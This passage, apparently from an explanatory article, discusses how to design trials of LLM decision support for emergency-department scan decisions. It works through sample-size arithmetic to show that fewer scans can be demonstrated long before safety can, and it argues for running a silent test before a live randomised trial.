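Researchers have run a randomised trial of LLM decision support in routine care, though not in emergency departments. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised clinical officers at 16 primary care facilities in Kenya. An emergency department could similarly randomise its doctors or shifts.

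The website Syfrah carries the registry entry for a study of an LLM system at Rambam, apparently SHAKED. The planned outcomes include diagnostic accuracy, usefulness to doctors, and how the system's recommendations compare with the recorded diagnoses, decisions to admit or discharge, and length of stay. These outcomes are sensible for a general assistant, but a trial of scan decisions would also have to count the injuries that doctors found late, which means following up patients who went home without a scan.

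Such a trial could show that a tool reduces the number of scans long before it could show that the tool is safe. If doctors scan 50% of patients without the tool and 45% with it, a trial with simple randomisation of patients would need about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Suppose doctors miss 1% of serious injuries with or without the tool. A trial with the same 80% chance of success would need about 3,100 seriously injured patients to rule out an increase of one percentage point. If 1% of patients are seriously injured, the trial would have to enrol about 310,000 patients. Randomising by doctor or shift would raise both numbers.

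The smaller trial would have only about 16 seriously injured patients in the group with the tool. Even if doctors missed none of them, the true miss rate could be as high as 21%, so a report of fewer scans and no missed injuries would not show that the tool is safe.

This is why a silent test on hundreds of injured patients should come first. It needs far fewer patients than a randomised trial to establish how often the tool itself misses an injury. A live trial can then measure what the silent test can't, such as whether doctors still open the tool late in a shift, how often they follow its advice, and how many scans they cancel. The hospitals would have to keep counting injuries found late after the trial ended, because only routine use is likely to involve enough patients to reveal a small increase in them.
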